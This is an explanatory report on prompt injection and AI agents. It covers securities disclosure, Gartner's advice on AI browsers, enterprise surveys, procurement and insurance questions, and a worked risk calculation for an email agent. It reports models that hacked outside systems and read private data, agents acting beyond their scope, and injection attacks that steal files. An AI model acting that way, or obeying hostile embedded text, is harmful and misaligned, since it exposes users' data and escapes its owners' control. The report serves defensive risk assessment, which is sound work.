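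A company can mislead investors by saying that something "could" or "may" happen when it already has. In 2018, Google discovered a software bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Also in 2021, the publisher Pearson paid a $1 million penalty after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that it had described a data breach as hypothetical when one had already occurred.

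American courts disagree on how to apply the rule. The appeals court that ruled against Alphabet took a similar view in 2023 of Facebook's warnings about the misuse of user data. Another appeals court had reasoned in 2015 that risk factors are about the future and that investors don't read them as a report on the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

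Anthropic's filing avoids this problem in at least two places by reporting past events alongside its warnings. According to NDTV Profit, the filing cites the September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. According to NDTV, it also discloses that four of Anthropic's models hacked into outside systems. In one of those incidents, a model gained administrator access and read a person's private information.

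Neither event was an indirect prompt injection. The hackers used Claude Code themselves, and the models in the other incidents were not following a stranger's hidden text. The press accounts mention no case in which an email or web page hijacked a customer's agent. Outsiders had already shown that this was possible, and Anthropic had paid for some of their reports. But a researcher's demonstration with no victims is unlikely to be material to a company that, according to CBS News, investors were expected to value at more than $1 trillion. If a large theft from customers had happened before the shares went on sale, however, a bare warning that attackers "may" get past the safeguards could have misled investors.

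The amount of warning in a filing is a poor guide to its quality. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that much of the filing is repetitive boilerplate and that Anthropic plays down the dangers to sound like a normal company. Boilerplate also gives weaker legal protection, because courts give more weight to cautionary language that is specific to the company's situation. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not apply to initial public offerings.

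An accurate risk factor does not necessarily protect a company from liability for its other statements. After Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into its customers' networks, the SEC sued the company over its risk factors and a security statement on its website. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claim about the risk factors, finding that they had warned investors adequately. The judge let the website claim continue because the SEC alleged that SolarWinds had described its password and access controls as strong when its staff knew they were poor. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before a verdict. An AI company that warns investors that its safeguards may fail could face a similar claim if it promised more protection on a product page than its own tests supported.

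## How do customers use the admissions?

Organisations mostly deal with the risk by having a person check an agent's results or by restricting what the agent can access. Fewer buy tools made to catch injections. A published attack success rate can help a buyer decide what to let an agent do, but the buyer needs much more information than that. Individual users get a short list of precautions, some of which are hard to follow. Use of agents grew quickly in the months after the developers' bluntest statements, and no one appears to have shown that the admissions slowed it.

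### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the consultancy Gartner advised organisations to keep AI browsers such as Comet and ChatGPT Atlas off employees' computers. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

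Indirect prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for advising a pause on AI browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several others. An agent may reason badly and book the wrong flight, or give a password to a phishing site. Employees may have it complete their security training for them. The browsers also send company data to the provider's cloud. Most of these problems would remain even with a perfect defence against injection, so the vendors' admissions support Gartner's advice but are not its main basis.

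Gartner meant the block to be temporary for most organisations, but said that those with a low tolerance for risk might need a longer one. Xu's January 2026 article, published in English by Computer Weekly as *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, explains how to run a pilot once the technology is safer. It says testers should know AI well, stick to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications, and watch the agent and stop it if it behaves oddly. The Japanese version, Xu (2026), *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由*, adds that firms already running pilots should turn off data retention and decide deliberately whether to connect the browser to company email.

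Xu also suggests experimenting with vendors the organisation already trusts, and gives Microsoft Edge as an example for firms that keep their data in Microsoft 365. This can limit where data goes, but it does little to prevent prompt injection, because an agent from a trusted vendor can still follow instructions on a hostile web page.

Gartner is not known to have revised its advice since, although the leading models now resist injections much better. Critics questioned whether organisations could follow the advice. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans seldom last, and preferred assessing the risks of each AI service. Gartner also recommends reviewing the AI service behind a browser, but Will Tran of the security firm Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that this is extremely difficult because vendors won't let customers audit a model's inner workings.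 A detailed system card is a partial substitute because it gives customers test results for models they can't inspect.

A company that bans an AI browser also has to deal with employees who already use it. According to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, the security firm Cyberhaven found in October 2025, the month Atlas launched, that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with it installed. The share was 40% in finance and 67% in technology. These figures count a company with one user the same as a company with a thousand, so they don't measure how heavily people used the browser.

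### What firms report doing

In December 2025 VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had bought and installed products made to filter prompts and detect abuse. Of these, 34.7% said yes. The rest said no or couldn't confirm it, and most of those without such tools had no clear plan to buy any.

A firm that relied on the classifiers built into Claude, or that kept its agents away from private data, would have answered no, so the other 65.3% were not necessarily unprotected. With 100 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points even if VentureBeat had chosen them at random.

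A larger survey in 2026 supports the view that firms look elsewhere first. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals how their organisations protect AI. Existing general security tools came first, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*).

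The parts that make an agent work were the least likely to have their own controls: the software connecting the model to its tools, the credentials the agent uses, and the prompts, retrieved content and memory it works from. A hostile email reaches the agent as retrieved content, and the agent's credentials determine how much damage an attack can do. Respondents most often named the content and the credentials as their biggest worries, so many seem to have understood the danger before their organisations had done much about it.

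One reason may be that nobody is clearly in charge of AI security. The head of security was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations, and one respondent in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. Respondents in this small group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls as those whose head of security was accountable.

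Large companies favour human checks. In April and May 2026, the consultancy KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion for its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). The most common approach, planned by 52% for the following 6 to 12 months, was to have a person validate agents' outputs without overseeing each action or decision. The figure in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) was 57%, but the difference is too small to mean much. KPMG's web summary of the first quarter gives a different figure, saying that 63% require human validation, up from 22% a year earlier.

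Validating outputs is a good way to catch a badly written report but a weak defence against injection. In the inbox example, a reviewer who reads only the output will approve it, because the summary looks normal and the theft is one of the actions that nobody oversees.

Restricting agents' access addresses the danger more directly. In the last quarter of 2025, 60% of the 130 leaders KPMG surveyed said they limited the sensitive data agents could access without human oversight. In early 2026, more than four in ten had identified high-risk uses where an agent may not make decisions alone. These rules resemble the security agencies' advice, but they work only if they are enforced.

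Research by the analyst firm EMA and the security company Cequence suggests that enforcement often lags. Only 34% of organisations checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it tried to act, according to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set once at the start. An injection can change what an agent does within seconds, long before the next review. Cequence sells software that checks authorisation when an agent acts, so it has an interest in the result. In the same research, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, counting near misses. That figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as manipulation.

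Surveys of large companies probably overstate how well prepared organisations are in general. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) includes charities as well as businesses. According to the security firm NCC Group, only about a quarter of the organisations in the survey that were using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks. This figure is more credible than most because the government has no security product to sell. But the interviews took place between August and December 2025, so many respondents had not yet seen the bluntest warnings.

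None of these figures shows how many firms attack their own agents before putting them to work.

### Turning an admission into a question

Buyers can use a vendor's admission to decide what to ask. In its June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat advised security teams to list their agents by surface, then ask each vendor for the attack success rate on each relevant surface, with and without safeguards. The vendor should also explain how the attacker worked. If the vendor has no rate for a surface, the buyer should treat the agent as untested there.

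A buyer needs the attack success rate for the surface it plans to use, rather than an average over several. With safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 2.09% of single attempts in coding and 0.5% in the browser, so a firm buying a coding agent would underestimate its risk by a factor of four if it used the browser figure. VentureBeat also recommends that the formal request to vendors require that the vendor tested with an adaptive attacker and that someone outside the company tried to break the product. The buyer also needs written confirmation of which safeguards its version includes.

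Customers can get claims about an agent's defences more easily than proof of them. Independent researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents for the AI Risk Quadrant and found independent verification for only 17% of the credit they gave for defences, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). Isolating the environment where an agent runs is one of the most useful defences for limiting damage, but it was among the hardest to verify. A customer could ask for an outside audit of that isolation or a trial account to test it.

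The same researchers found that 38% of the agents completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. A log of a payment to a criminal helps investigators but doesn't return the money, so a buyer should ask which actions can't be undone and what stops the agent before it takes them.

A published rate applies to one version of a product on one date, so customers benefit from a notice clause in the contract. A useful clause would require the vendor to tell the customer when it changes the model, the safeguards or the default permissions, and when it learns of an attack that works on the customer's set-up. This could have helped users of the three coding agents that Aonan Guan attacked, because the makers paid for Guan's reports but published no advisory.

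A liability clause determines who pays when the agent causes a loss. It matters especially for purely financial losses, which American product liability law mostly doesn't cover. A vendor that has disclosed a limit can argue that the customer accepted the risk. The customer will probably have more success asking the vendor to guarantee particular safeguards than to guarantee that no attack will succeed. For example, the vendor could agree to pay if its agent sent a file without requesting confirmation as it was supposed to.

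The buyer should ask its insurer similar questions. Policies often set separate limits for losses from a break-in and losses from a payment by a deceived employee. A hijacked agent fits neither category well, because nobody broke in and no employee was deceived. If a policy excludes losses from AI, or from weaknesses the firm knew about, a vendor's public admission could make it harder to claim. The buyer is better off agreeing on coverage in writing before the agent has access to the accounts.

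All these questions are for somebody who is buying the agent on the organisation's behalf. Eugene Neelou, who leads the AI Risk Quadrant, told Help Net Security that coding and computer-use agents have the weakest defences and could do the most damage, and that employees often adopt them without going through procurement. In a July survey of executives by the security company WitnessAI (2026), only 18% said their security team had formally listed and approved every agent. At the other firms, an employee may have accepted the vendor's terms without anyone in security reading the system card.

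### Choosing permissions for a shared mailbox

Suppose that in June 2026 a wholesaler wants an agent to write about 200 email replies a day to customers and strangers. The firm looks at Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8, which was then new. The four surfaces tested don't include email, so the firm uses the browser test as the nearest match, because its agent would open the mailbox in a browser. In that test, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with the safeguards in Anthropic's own products and 31.5% without them.

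The firm guesses that it will receive 10 hostile emails a month, or 120 a year. With the safeguards, it should expect 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^120 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

Without the safeguards, the firm should expect 120 × 0.315 ≈ 38 successful attacks a year. This rules out building the agent on the API unless the firm can add equivalent protection.

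The firm can accept a 45% chance of a mislabelled message but not of losing its customer files, so it lets the agent sort mail and draft replies freely and looks for limits on everything else. Having an employee approve all 200 replies at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes a day, and the employee would probably soon stop reading them.

The firm then considers a rule that the agent may write only to the person who sent the message. In an attack that person is the criminal, so the agent could deliver the stolen data by replying. A better rule limits what the agent can read. While it works on a message, ordinary software lets it open only the orders that belong to the sender's verified address. A hijacked reply can then reveal little that the sender didn't already know.

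That leaves about ten unusual requests a day, such as refunds and changes to bank details, and an employee has to approve each one. For new bank details, the employee also calls the customer on a number already in the firm's records. The call matters because approval alone may not catch much. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the employee did no better, approval would reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.6 a year to 0.6 × 0.864 ≈ 0.52. People probably pay more attention to ten unusual requests than to a constant stream, but the limit on data doesn't depend on their attention.

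The firm has now used the published rate to reject one version of the product and decide where it needs strict limits. But the calculation depends on a guess about how many hostile emails will arrive, and no test of a model can provide that number. If the true number is 100 a month, the expected number of successes rises to six a year. The average is also a poor predictor of how often a criminal who has practised on the same product will succeed.

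The rate also doesn't measure how much damage the successful attacks did. Because the wholesaler's set-up differs from the one tested, the firm should follow VentureBeat's last piece of advice and run its own test, with a threshold the agent must meet. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, it would need to try about 300 different injections and have them all fail, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

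### Warnings for individual users

People who use agents at home have no security team to do these calculations. OpenAI advises them to limit the agent's access to accounts, check its confirmation requests and give it narrow instructions. Limiting access doesn't help with email, because an agent can't read a mailbox without access to it. According to the Menlo report, 36% of consumers have already given agents access to their email, though this figure doesn't measure how many had read a warning first.

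Narrow instructions can also be difficult to give. In an explainer for users, OpenAI describes someone who asks an agent to respond to the emails that arrived overnight. An attacker's message tricks the agent into finding and sharing the user's bank statements. More specific instructions would be safer, but to write them the user would first have to look through the inbox, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save.

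Anthropic asked even more of users when it launched Cowork in January 2026. On its support page, it warned them about granting access to sensitive files and told them to limit the agent to trusted sites. It also told them to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Researchers at PromptArmor, who had found a way to steal files through Cowork, replied that nobody should expect non-technical users to recognise such actions.

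Willison had the same objection. He liked the idea of Cowork because Claude Code had always been a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", and non-developers needed a friendlier version. But that version also attracts users who don't know what the agent's normal steps look like and are therefore unlikely to notice an abnormal one. Even an expert might have missed PromptArmor's attack, which sent the files through Anthropic's own API, and this is a strong argument against relying on users to monitor an agent.

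The argument is weaker against confirmations, because a confirmation shows the user a single action before it happens, while monitoring requires the user to pick out one bad step among many. Someone who asked for an out-of-office reply can refuse to send a resignation letter without having heard of prompt injection. This is the best argument for OpenAI's practice of asking users before purchases and emails.

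The confirmation has to contain something the user can judge, such as the recipient's address and the name of the attachment. "Allow the agent to continue?" would be almost useless. Confirmations also have to be rare enough that people still read them, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people often don't. The experiment is direct evidence of how people approve commands in a coding tool, but not of whether they read help pages or change their behaviour afterwards. Erich Kron of KnowBe4 told TechNewsWorld that employees forget a warning about AI browsers unless someone repeats it regularly. KnowBe4 sells training that repeats such warnings, but his claim is plausible, and home users usually have nobody to remind them.

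### Have the admissions changed adoption?

The warnings do not appear to have stopped companies from using agents. In KPMG's surveys, the share of organisations that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 26% in the last (KPMG, 2026). It was more than half in the first quarter of 2026, just after OpenAI, Gartner and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published their warnings, and 53% in the second. Each survey covered a different group of leaders, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Adoption might also have risen even faster without the warnings.

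Security concerns seem to delay some projects. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports on a 2026 survey of 750 enterprise leaders by Osterman Research and AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. In the survey, 86% said their organisation had delayed deploying agents because of concerns about data security and governance. But those concerns cover much more than prompt injection. A company might delay an agent because too many employees can open its payroll files, without having read anything from OpenAI or Anthropic.

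Many executives adopt agents despite worrying about the risks. In the WitnessAI survey, 91% were concerned that agents increased their financial risk, but 64% thought the value outweighed the risks and 70% were already using or piloting agents that can act autonomously. Some may have read the vendors' admissions and accepted the risk, while others may never have seen them. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to ask buyers what they had read before deciding, and compare the choices of those who had read the admissions with those of similar buyers who hadn't.
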